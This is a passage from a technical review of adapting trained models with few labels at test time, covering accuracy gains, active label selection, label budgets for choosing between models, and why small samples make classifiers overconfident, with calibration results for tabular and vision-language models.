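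A few labels per class can add up to a large sample when there are many classes. With 65 classes, labelling 5 to 16 images per class takes 325 to 1,040 labels. PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches, has seven classes, so the same range is 35 to 112 labels. Accuracy on PACS rose from 84.5% to 91.4%. DomainNet has 345 classes, so even five images per class takes 1,725 labels. Accuracy there rose from 45.2% to 51.6%.

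The gain was largest where the source model did worst. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose by 12.5 points for artworks and 12.6 for clip art, where the source model scored about 61% and 56%. It rose by 6.8 points for product pictures and 4.8 for photographs, where the source model scored about three-quarters. The update also helped a better source model. It raised a transformer network's accuracy on OfficeHome from 79.1% to 87.3%, removing 39% of its errors, compared with 28% for the older network used in the figures above.

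On this evidence, the title of *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2023) is too strong as a general rule. F-mix, which trains offline on all the unlabelled images of the new style, scored 77.4% on OfficeHome, slightly above the 76.5% that Luo and colleagues reached with labels. Labels can also fail to help. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on PACS, two earlier few-shot methods, L² and DELTA, scored 76.3% on sketches, below the unadapted network's 80.9%.

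### One speaker's voice

In one speech recognition study, the gain changed with the size of the model. Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues (2026), in *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice*, adapted Whisper, a general speech recogniser, to an Italian woman whose medical condition affects her voice. They had 215 recordings, 22 minutes in total. In each round they trained on 213, used one to decide when to stop training, and transcribed the remaining one as the test. They repeated this until they had tested on every recording.

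Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into internal features, and a decoder, which writes the words. Giaimis and colleagues added LoRA weights to the encoder, the decoder or both. They report word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Model size (parameters) | No update | Encoder and decoder | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
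| 39 million | 68.8% | 53.8% | 60.3% | 68.1% |
| 74 million | 46.2% | 35.0% | 42.4% | 47.5% |
| 244 million | 23.2% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| 769 million | 12.2% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 12.8% |

Updating both parts lowered the error by 15.0 and 11.2 points for the two smallest models, but by only 3.6 and 1.8 points for the two larger ones. Much of this difference arises because the larger models started with lower error. As a share of the original error, the reductions were much closer, at 22% and 24% for the smaller models and 16% and 15% for the larger ones.

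In this study, every model without an update beat the next smaller model with one, for example 23.2% against 35.0%. On ARC, by contrast, Llama models with one and three billion parameters reached the same score after the update, although the larger one had started ahead. A larger model is therefore worth including in the comparison before collecting labels, if it is feasible to run one.

Updating only the decoder made three of the four models worse. This is plausible if the mismatch lies in the sound of the voice, which the decoder receives only through the encoder's features. Updating only the encoder helped the small models but slightly harmed the largest. Even updating both parts did not always help. The 244-million-parameter model's error rose from 19.0% to 20.8% on recordings longer than six seconds, and the largest model's error stayed at 31.4% on the shortest recordings.

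These results come from one speaker, and Giaimis and colleagues ran no significance tests. The recording conditions are also unknown, so part of the gain may come from adapting to a microphone or a room. That part is just as useful for a device that always uses the same microphone, but it is weaker evidence about pathological voices in general.

### Which inputs to label

All the experiments so far start from a given set of labelled examples. In active test-time adaptation, the running system instead selects some of the incoming inputs for a person to label. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) tested this on PACS with a network trained only on photographs. The network then received artworks, cartoons and sketches, one style after another. Without updates, its accuracy averaged 43.4% across these three styles. The paper's method, SimATTA, raised the average to 82.7% with fewer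 than 300 labels in total, and to 85.2% with up to 500.

The first few hundred labels produced most of the gain, and the extra ones added only 2.4 points. The labels also prevented a collapse in accuracy. Without labels, Tent with ten gradient steps per batch averaged 29.6% on the three new styles, well below the network it started from, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 99.7% to 62.6%. SimATTA, which used the labels, kept 98.8% on photographs.

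Those figures compare some labels with none, so they don't show whether the choice of images to label matters. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) study that choice in *WISE-ATTA*. Their system receives images in batches of 64 and lowers the entropy of its predictions on every batch. It can request at most one label per batch, so it has to select when to request one and for which image.

The method requests a label when the batch has many confident predictions compared with recent batches, because a correction should work better while the model is mostly right. To choose the image, it compares the current network with one that uses a running average of past weights, and picks the image on which the two disagree most. The model's answer on such images is still changing. Labelling the image with the highest-entropy prediction is a more familiar approach, but it did worst in Huzaifa and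 colleagues' comparison. They suggest that high-entropy images are often too ambiguous for a single label to help.

One label per 320 images (five batches) cut one network's error from 58.0% to 53.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ordinary objects. On sketches, a transformer's error fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. Both starting figures include label-free updates, so these gains come from adding the labels. With three labels for every five batches, the error was almost as low as with one for every batch.

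The selection rules made less difference than having some labels at all. With one label for every two batches, the rules lowered the average error by 0.4 points for one network and 1.1 points for the other, compared with an earlier method that spread its labels evenly.

In some of these tests, the labels hardly helped. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. When the network returned to its original weights before each new kind of damage, the best label-free method had an error of 52.0%, and WISE-ATTA, with one label per batch, had 51.6%. SimATTA, with three labels per batch, did worse than both, at 54.1%. The gap was wider when the network kept its updated weights through all 15 kinds of damage, with an error of 56.9% for the best label-free method and 53.3% for WISE-ATTA. On ImageNet-C, labels seem most useful for stopping errors from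 building up over a long run.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong, a standard network had an error of 99.8% with the best-known label-free methods and 97.7% with one label per batch. A source model that gets nearly everything wrong probably has few useful features for those labels to build on. Active methods also get much worse when labels arrive late, according to Huzaifa and colleagues. An expert who needs a day to label an image would be too slow to correct a model that updates every few seconds.

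The next table shows label counts and results. The figures are accuracies, except in the speech rows, which give word error. The last column shows how the number of errors changed, which makes it easier to compare models with different starting points.

| Task and study | Labels | Before | After | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 400 puzzles (Akyürek and colleagues) | 2–7 pairs per puzzle | 18.3% | 47.1% | −35% |
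| BIG-Bench Hard, average (Akyürek and colleagues) | 10 per task | 50.5% | 57.8% | −15% |
| Boolean Expressions (Akyürek and colleagues) | 10 | 85.7% | 80.4% | +37% |
| PACS, trained on three styles (Luo and colleagues) | 35–112 | 84.5% | 91.4% | −44% |
| OfficeHome (Luo and colleagues) | 325–1,040 | 67.4% | 76.5% | −28% |
| PACS, trained on photographs only (Gui and colleagues) | under 300 | 43.4% | 82.7% | −69% |
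| Speech, smallest model (Giaimis and colleagues) | 213 recordings | 68.8% error | 53.8% error | −22% |
| Speech, largest model (Giaimis and colleagues) | 213 recordings | 12.2% error | 10.4% error | −15% |
| Speech, largest model, decoder only (Giaimis and colleagues) | 213 recordings | 12.2% error | 12.8% error | +5% |
| ImageNet-R, compared with label-free updates (Huzaifa and colleagues) | 1 per 320 images | 42.0% | 46.1% | −7% |
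| ImageNet-A, compared with label-free updates (Huzaifa and colleagues) | 1 per 64 images | 0.2% | 2.3% | −2% |

The number of labels doesn't predict the gain well. Fewer than 300 labels removed 69% of the errors of a network trained only on photographs, while 213 recordings removed 15% of the errors of the largest speech model. The two PACS rows use the same images, and the gain is bigger where the source model had trained on a single style. This fits the earlier one-step calculation, in which labels help most when the source model makes the same mistake on many inputs. The comparison is rough because the studies use different models and baselines, and some of the "after" figures include voting or further updates without labels.

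### When to leave the model alone

An adaptation that helps on average can still lower accuracy on a particular batch. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a common adaptation, recalculating a network's normalisation statistics from the incoming batch, with averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image. On PACS, this worked well when the four styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the images arrived grouped by class, so that a batch might be nearly all dogs, accuracy was 22.6%, against 50.9% for the unchanged network. This method takes no gradient step, but entropy minimisation often relies on the same batch statistics.

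PORTAL addresses this by using labels to choose between several versions of the model, including the unchanged one. It records every version's predictions before requesting a label, so each label can be used to test all of them. In the class-by-class stream, choosing a version for each batch gave 51.3% accuracy, which avoids the collapse but is barely better than the unchanged model.

In another PACS experiment, always using the alternative version lost 5.8 points compared with the existing model. Using it only on batches where it made fewer errors than the existing model on three labelled images gained 2.3 points, or 1.8 if the labelled images don't count towards the score. The three images came from those on which the two versions disagreed most. With three random images, the gain was 0.9. The method needed many labels, however, with three for each of 816 batches, or about 2,450 in total.

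Choosing between versions batch by batch can also lose some of the benefit. On ImageNet-C, always using the alternative gained 1.4 points, while using it selectively gained 0.6. When one version is almost always better, rejecting it for a batch is likely to be a mistake.

### How many labels it takes to know

Someone with a small target sample faces a simpler form of the same question: is the updated model better than the source model at all? Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in accuracy, and let $d$ be the share of inputs that exactly one of the two models gets right. Each randomly chosen labelled input scores $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ for the updated model, with mean $\Delta$ and variance $d - \Delta^2$. After $m$ labels, the chance of preferring the worse model is roughly

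$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\Delta}{\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A small labelled sample can confirm a large gain in accuracy but not a small one. Suppose the update corrects 6% of inputs and introduces errors on 4%, a gain of 2 points. With 75 labels, the chance of picking the wrong model is about 29%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 670 labels. If the update gains 20 points and only one of the two models is right on 30% of inputs, 20 labels are enough to reduce the chance to 4%. Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty with real predictions on two kinds of damaged images, where 75 labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse of two versions.

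Inputs on which the two models agree don't help compare them, so it makes sense to label the inputs on which they disagree first. But if the selection favours one model, labelling more inputs the same way won't remove the bias. If the bias shifts the apparent difference by $b$, then $\Delta$ in the numerator becomes $\Delta + b$. When that sum is negative, adding labels makes it more likely that the wrong model is chosen.

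The labels used to test the updated model also have to be new to it, because examples it has trained on will make it look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues use each label twice, first to score predictions the system has already made and then to train it for later batches. With 393 labels per stream on PACS, they trained a correction to the network's class scores this way and reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for the best fixed rule in that comparison. Using the trained correction on every batch would have given 73.0%, so the option of declining the update didn't help here.

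Labelling can stop long before the choice is certain, with little loss of accuracy. PORTAL stops when the labels left in its budget couldn't change the decision, or when the possible gain in accuracy doesn't justify another label. On PACS it used 140 labels per stream and reached 59.35% accuracy. A rule that continued until confidence in the choice was high used 393 and reached 59.39%.

A decision based on old labels also goes out of date. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which answers were correct while keeping the images and the models' predictions the same. A selector that gave full weight to all its past labels requested no new ones and kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving less weight to older labels raised accuracy to 67.7%. Unlabelled images can't reveal this kind of change, called concept shift, so a site that keeps using an updated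 model needs to label a few new inputs from time to time.

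## Why can a few labelled examples make a model overconfident?

An update can improve a model's answers and still make its probabilities worse. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, but the NLL also depends on the gaps between the logits. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by widening these gaps. Confidence then rises on new inputs too, including those the model gets wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives this explanation for the overconfidence of large image classifiers, but does not claim to have proved it.

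### A worked example

Take a classifier with two classes, and suppose that the logit of the class it chooses is always ahead of the other by the same margin $m$. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$ on every input. It classifies all of its training examples correctly, but only 80% of new inputs. A correct prediction has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a wrong one has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m}) + m$, so the averages are

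$$L_{\text{train}} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\,m.$$

| Margin $m$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test NLL | ECE on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.527 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 | 0.182 |

At a margin of 1 the model is underconfident, so training improves its calibration until the margin reaches 1.386, where its confidence matches its accuracy. Each further step makes it more overconfident, while the training loss keeps falling and test accuracy stays at 80%.

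The slope of the test NLL with respect to $m$ is confidence minus accuracy, $1/(1+e^{-m}) - 0.8$, so the test NLL is lowest where the model is calibrated, at $m = 1.386$. The slope of the training loss is confidence minus 1, which is negative at every margin. The training loss therefore keeps falling as $m$ grows past 1.386, and can't be used to find that stopping point.

Only wrong predictions increase the loss. As the margin grows from 1 to 4, the loss on a correct prediction falls from 0.313 to 0.018, while the loss on a wrong one rises from 1.313 to 4.018. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 150 passes through the data, the average test NLL began to rise. The increase came entirely from misclassified images, and the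 loss on the others kept falling.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which helps explain why accuracy can keep improving. But if that boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss also grows without limit.

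In Soudry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, the validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18 between passes 2,000 and 4,000, even though the training error was 0% and the validation error barely moved, from 8.92% to 8.90%. They argue that such a rise doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise watching the error rate instead. This is good advice for someone who uses only the model's top answer, but the model has become worse for a doctor who orders a second test whenever it is less than 90% sure.

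Stopping early doesn't fully resolve the conflict between accuracy and calibration. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the saved version of their network with the best validation ECE had a significantly higher test error than later versions.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so "larger logits" is imprecise. Adding 10 to each of the logits 2, 1 and 0 makes them all larger but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) examined CLIP, the general-purpose image model, after updates on a few examples per class. Its corrections improved calibration by narrowing the range of the logits, although the overall size of the logits stayed the same or grew.

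### Why a small sample makes it worse

A flexible model can fit a small sample perfectly. If the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, the last layer alone can separate them, whatever their labels. With 50 images and 2,048 features, they almost always are, so the model can learn even wrong labels with full confidence. A good source model may need only a few steps to fit the sample perfectly, because it already classifies most of it correctly.

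Suppose instead that the classifier in the worked example can get only 90% of its training examples right. Its training loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.197, where its confidence is 90%. On new inputs it is overconfident by 10 points, which equals the gap between its training and test accuracy. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports a similar relationship in real networks. They were often well calibrated on their training data, and their calibration worsened on new data by no more than their accuracy did. More labels usually narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, so they should also improve calibration.

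If a model can fit its sample perfectly and trains indefinitely, its confidence approaches 100% and its ECE approaches its test error, which is 20% in the worked example. Language models can come close to this limit. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. With 580 training examples, the test error was 22.0% and the ECE was 20.5%. With 2,258 examples, the error was 15.5% and the ECE was 14.8%. If nearly all of the ECE was overconfidence, average confidence was about 99% in both cases. In that case, the larger sample improved calibration only by making the model more accurate.

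A very short update may stop well before this. In the worked example, if gradient descent acts directly on $m$ in small steps, going from a margin of 1 to 4 takes about 33 times as many steps as going from 1 to 1.386. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) describes the same pattern in practice. Training helped at first, but further training changed the model's confidence more than it improved classification.

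A full update can enlarge the logits through every layer at once, not just the last. In a three-layer ReLU network with no biases or normalisation, making every weight 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. A full update won't necessarily leave the model worse calibrated than a last-layer update, since training may change each weight much less. The Winogrande results also show that freezing most of the weights doesn't prevent overconfidence.

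### Examples the model already gets right

Training on a labelled example can raise a model's confidence without correcting a mistake. If the model already gives the right answer with 73% confidence, the NLL is still 0.31, and the gradient still pushes the logits apart. Suppose a hospital labels 50 images and the source model is right on 40 of them. Training on those 40 mostly makes the model more certain, and only the other ten contain mistakes to correct.

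Wang and colleagues tested this on language models. They sorted training questions into "known" ones, which the model already tended to answer correctly, and "unknown" ones, and built equal-sized training sets with different proportions of each. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew, and even a small share had an effect. The pattern appeared in four language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B with both LoRA and updates to all weights.

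The training curves fit the explanation. When Llama 3 8B trained only on known questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. The model ended up more than 85% confident on average, even on questions it got wrong. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Timing may explain part of this difference. The model takes longer to learn unknown questions, so after the same number of steps it may not have reached the stage where only its confidence can grow. The worked example suggests that it would eventually become overconfident if it learned all the unknown questions and training continued.

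Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but made it worse on OpenBookQA, so discarding them is not a reliable solution. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps every example and penalises high confidence only where the model's loss is already low. With one form of the penalty, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to all examples, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy. The CogCalib results are better evidence than the training curves that the known examples cause much of the overconfidence, because the method changes how the model learns from those examples without changing the data.

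### Class frequencies that differ from those in use

The mix of classes in the target sample can distort the model's probabilities even if the logits don't grow too large. Suppose a hospital labels equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, but only 10% of its patients have a tumour. A model that fits the sample well may give an image an 80% chance of showing a tumour, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds of a tumour among the hospital's patients are one-ninth of those in the sample, so the correct odds for this image are 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

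The error goes the other way for healthy images. When the model gives an 80% chance that an image is healthy, the correct figure is 97%. A balanced sample therefore makes the model overconfident when it predicts the rare class and underconfident when it predicts the common one, so the ECE depends on how often it predicts each. If the hospital knows how common tumours are, and each class looks the same there as in the sample, it can correct this by adding $\log(1/9) = -2.2$ to the tumour logit.

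Randomly choosing which images to label avoids deliberate imbalance, but the sample can still be imbalanced by chance. In a random sample of 50 images, a condition with a true frequency of 10% will often appear three to seven times.

### Classes missing from the sample

A small sample may also miss a class entirely. If 2% of a laboratory's cells are of a rare type, 50 random images have a 36% chance of including none. Every training example then pushes the rare type's logit down, because the gradient of the NLL with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c$, which is positive, when $c$ is not the correct class. When $c$ is correct, the gradient is $p_c - 1$, which is negative, so examples of a class push its logit up.

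Suppose the model gives an image of the rare type a logit of 2 for the correct class and 1 for a common class before the update. It chooses the correct class with 73% confidence. If the update lowers the correct logit by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5, the model chooses the common class with 88% confidence.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose on classes missing from its fine-tuning data. They took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and updated all its weights on two sets of images in other styles, ImageNet-R renditions and sketches. The fine-tuning data covered half the classes in each set, and the test covered all of them. Accuracy on the missing classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

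The network retained what it had learned about the absent classes. When it had to choose only among them, its accuracy rose after the update from 25% to 38% on ImageNet-R and from 30% to 55% on sketches. Its features had adapted to the new styles, and the absent classes kept their order relative to one another because training lowered their logits in nearly the same way. The network failed because those logits were now too low compared with the logits of the classes in the training examples.

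This suggests adding a constant $\gamma$ to the logits of all absent classes after training. Mai and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ in two ways that need no examples of those classes. The average logit gap is the difference between the logits of absent classes and those of the incorrect classes in the sample, averaged over the training images. Pseudo cross-validation hides some of the sample's classes, trains on the rest, and picks the $\gamma$ that gives the hidden and trained classes similar accuracy.

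| ImageNet-R and sketches, average accuracy | Classes in the sample | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| After the update | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| With $\gamma$ from the average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| With $\gamma$ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

The two estimates gave similar overall accuracy but very different accuracy within each group. On another benchmark of eight image datasets, pseudo cross-validation lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, while the average logit gap raised it to 66.8%. The training sets for ImageNet-R and sketches were also large, at about 12,600 and 20,400 images. Far fewer images would provide less information for estimating $\gamma$, and Mai and colleagues found smaller benefits when the sample contained fewer classes.

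In the paper's title, "calibration" means putting the logits of the two groups on the same scale. The results measure only accuracy, so they don't show that the corrected probabilities match how often the model is right. The remedy assumes that the missing classes occur at the site. If a laboratory never sees a certain cell type, a lower logit for that type is an improvement.

### Why training without labels is more direct

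Entropy minimisation raises confidence from the first step, whether or not the predictions are correct. In the worked example, the average entropy on new inputs falls from 0.582 at a margin of 1 to 0.500 at 1.386 and 0.090 at 4, even though the test NLL rises from 0.500 to 0.818 between the last two margins. Entropy minimisation uses no labels, so it doesn't correct this overconfidence. If the model trained on labels for these inputs, the 20% that it gets wrong would pull the margin back towards 1.386 or teach it better answers.

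The method relies on confident predictions usually being correct. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes this as a correlation across images, so lowering the entropy of one prediction doesn't necessarily make it more likely to be right.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration error while Tent updated a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The error rose steadily to about three times its starting value. The type of noise stayed the same throughout, so a change in the images can't explain the increase.

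Overconfidence can appear even when the updates are small and don't accumulate. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts only CLIP's text prompt, separately for each image, to lower the entropy of CLIP's average prediction over several altered copies of that image. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten datasets. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, but average ECE rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. On the aircraft dataset, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 23.4% and ECE rose from 5.1% to 16.8%.

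On Caltech, the set of everyday objects, ECE fell from 5.5% to 4.5%. CLIP was already right on 93% of those images, so it was probably underconfident there, and greater confidence improved its calibration.

The overconfidence comes from the choice of loss, and training without labels can use a loss other than entropy. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) updated four small language models with a different label-free signal, designed to improve calibration, and cut their ECE by 56% to 78%.

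Labels are an advantage over entropy minimisation only while the model still makes mistakes on the labelled examples. Once it gets them all right, lowering the NLL and lowering the entropy both make it more confident.

### When the argument fails

A strong enough penalty on the weights stops the logits from growing. In the worked example, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$ to the training loss makes the margin settle at a finite value:

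| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Final confidence | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 80% |
| 0.144 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 80% |

The right strength for weight decay depends on the model's accuracy on new inputs, which a small sample measures poorly, and too much weight decay makes the model underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the point of best accuracy, so tuning it for accuracy will tend to leave it too weak for good calibration. L2-SP limits the growth of the weights by pulling them towards the source model. This also keeps the model's confidence near its original level, which doesn't help if the source model was already overconfident on the new data.

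An underconfident source model can become more confident without becoming overconfident, as in the first steps of the worked example. An update can also improve the calibration of an overconfident model if it raises accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a new scanner has reduced a model's accuracy to 60%, while its average confidence is still 73%. If an update raises accuracy to 80% and confidence to 85%, overconfidence falls from 13 percentage points to 5. This can't happen in the worked example because accuracy is held fixed, but the purpose of test-time training is often to reduce a high error rate.

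Finally, a large sample may contain examples that the model can't get right without memorising them, and these keep its confidence down. Nobody's "likes" are fully predictable, which may be why a language model fine-tuned to predict them reached an ECE of only 0.0056 in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026). But more data doesn't always reduce overconfidence. The classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) was overconfident by 4.8 points with 5% of its training data and by 6.6 points with all of it.

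## What happens to calibration in experiments?

Experiments have found that an update can either improve or damage a model's calibration. Many of the reported differences are small, though, and expected calibration error (ECE) is a noisy measure. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a small test set.

### How much of the measured error is noise?

Suppose a hospital keeps 50 labelled images for testing. Its model has 80% confidence in every prediction and is right 80% of the time in the long run, so it is perfectly calibrated. The number of correct answers among 50 images still varies by chance, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

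$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} = 0.057.$$

ECE averages the absolute values of errors, and for a normally distributed error this average is about 0.8 times the standard error. The hospital should therefore expect an ECE of about 4.5% even from a perfectly calibrated model. Reducing this to 1% would take about 1,000 images.

ECE is noisier when the predictions fall into several bins, because each bin holds fewer of them. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at each of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% confidence, its expected ECE is about 8%. If a hospital measures 8% before an update and 5% after it, the two models may be equally well calibrated. With so few images, comparing average confidence with accuracy over the whole test set is better. This comparison is less noisy and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, though overconfidence on some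 images can cancel underconfidence on others.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026), a study of calibration in the language model RoBERTa, uses ten bins. It also reports the Brier score, which doesn't require bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A better Brier score can come from higher accuracy as well as better calibration, so it can't replace ECE.

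Calibration also varies from one training run to the next. When Trojan and Gebala updated all of RoBERTa's weights on a task with 2,500 training examples, ECE averaged 10.4%, with a spread of 4.5 points between runs that differed only in random seed. On that task, a single run of each method isn't enough to tell whether a difference of two or three points comes from the methods or the seeds.

### Six models for tables

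In *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested six models that predict one column of a table from the others. A typical task is to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. The models use in-context learning, so the experiment compares giving a model the labelled rows as input with also training it on them.

The full update trained every weight for up to ten passes through the data, with early stopping. Episodic training instead draws 48 to 512 labelled rows as context and trains the model to predict other rows from them, much like the leave-one-out tasks for language models. The next table has averages over TALENT, a collection of 155 datasets.

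| Model | ECE, no update | ECE, full update | ECE, episodic | Accuracy, no update | Accuracy, full update | Accuracy, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 2.2% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| OrionBiX | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| OrionMSP | 2.2% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| TabDPT | 3.1% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| TabPFN | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
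| Mitra | 22.4% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 64.2% |

The full update made four of the six models clearly worse calibrated, but rising confidence can't be the main reason in every case. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so TabICL's average confidence was at least 82.5% before the update and at most 84.4% after it. It therefore rose by less than two points, while accuracy fell by eight. OrionMSP's figures lead to the same conclusion. Both models lost accuracy while staying about as confident as before, unlike the usual account of overconfidence, in which confidence rises while accuracy holds steady.

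Episodic training did less damage to TabICL and both Orion models, perhaps because it keeps the format in which these models make their predictions. But it isn't reliably safe. On TabZilla, a collection of 27 datasets, it raised TabICL's ECE from 3.7% to 20.3% and lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 69.6%.

Mitra's calibration improved the most, with its ECE falling from 22.4% to 3.3%. Its accuracy without an update was only 39%, less than half that of any other model, so the starting point may reflect a poor set-up more than a typical source model. After episodic training, its ECE was among the lowest in the group, but more than a third of its predictions were still wrong.

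Tables with fewer than 1,000 rows are the closest match to a small target sample, and on these, all five models that started above 80% accuracy became less accurate after the full update. TabICL fell from 83.0% to 67.5% and OrionBiX from 83.3% to 71.6%, while OrionMSP, TabPFN and TabDPT each lost about one point. TabPFN made the clearest gain from a full update, rising from 91.3% to 93.5% on tables with more than 100 columns. Tanna and colleagues recommend in-context learning without an update for small datasets, and the accuracy results support this. They don't report ECE by dataset size, so the damage to calibration on small tables could be larger or smaller than the averages.

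The study also tested LoRA and reports that parameter-efficient updates give more stable calibration than full updates. The published figures can't support this, because every LoRA row in the calibration table is identical to the corresponding row without LoRA, for all five models and all three collections. This is almost certainly a copying error, since the ECE values match to four decimal places even where the accuracies are far apart. On TALENT, for example, TabICL's accuracy was 56.9% with LoRA and 76.7% with the full update.

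All four authors work at Lexsi Labs and created OrionMSP and OrionBiX, two of the six models. The experiments also ran on TabTune, a software library from the same company (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025). The authors therefore have an interest in the ranking of the models, where OrionMSP does well without an update. This is less of a concern for the results on updates, because the full update hurt their own models badly.

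In these benchmark tasks, the training and test rows come from the same table. Most of the models originally learned from artificial tables, so any real table differs from that data, but nobody measured by how much. The results apply more directly to deciding whether to train on labelled rows at all than to moving a model from one hospital to another.

### Prompts that suit some classes and not others

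An update can damage calibration even when it trains very few parameters. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, replaces the words before the class name with a trainable prompt. After training, the prompt can be used with any class name, including those of classes that had no labelled images.

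In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) divided the classes of 11 image datasets into two groups. They trained prompts on 16 labelled images per class from one group and tested on both. MaPLe trains prompts on both the image and text sides. KgCoOp trains text prompts as CoOp does, but adds a penalty that keeps the resulting class descriptions close to those from CLIP's handwritten prompt.

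| Method | ECE, trained classes | ECE, unseen classes | Accuracy, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.6% | 4.4% | 74.3% |
| CoOp | 6.4% | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| MaPLe | 3.2% | 5.8% | 75.2% |
| KgCoOp | 6.0% | 3.7% | 73.7% |

CoOp nearly tripled the ECE on unseen classes and lowered accuracy on them by six points. The worst case was a dataset of aircraft types, where ECE on unseen classes rose from 6.6% to 30.4% and accuracy fell from 35.9% to 24.8%. On the trained classes, CoOp raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 81.0%, so the update would have looked successful to someone who tested only those.

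*M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) tested nine prompt-tuning methods on ten of these datasets. CoOp again had the worst calibration on unseen classes, with an ECE of 12.6%, while five of the nine methods had a slightly lower ECE than unadapted CLIP (4.7%). With SigLIP, another model that matches images to text, CoOp raised ECE on unseen classes from 3.2% to 6.9%. The two papers share an author and each proposes its own remedy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

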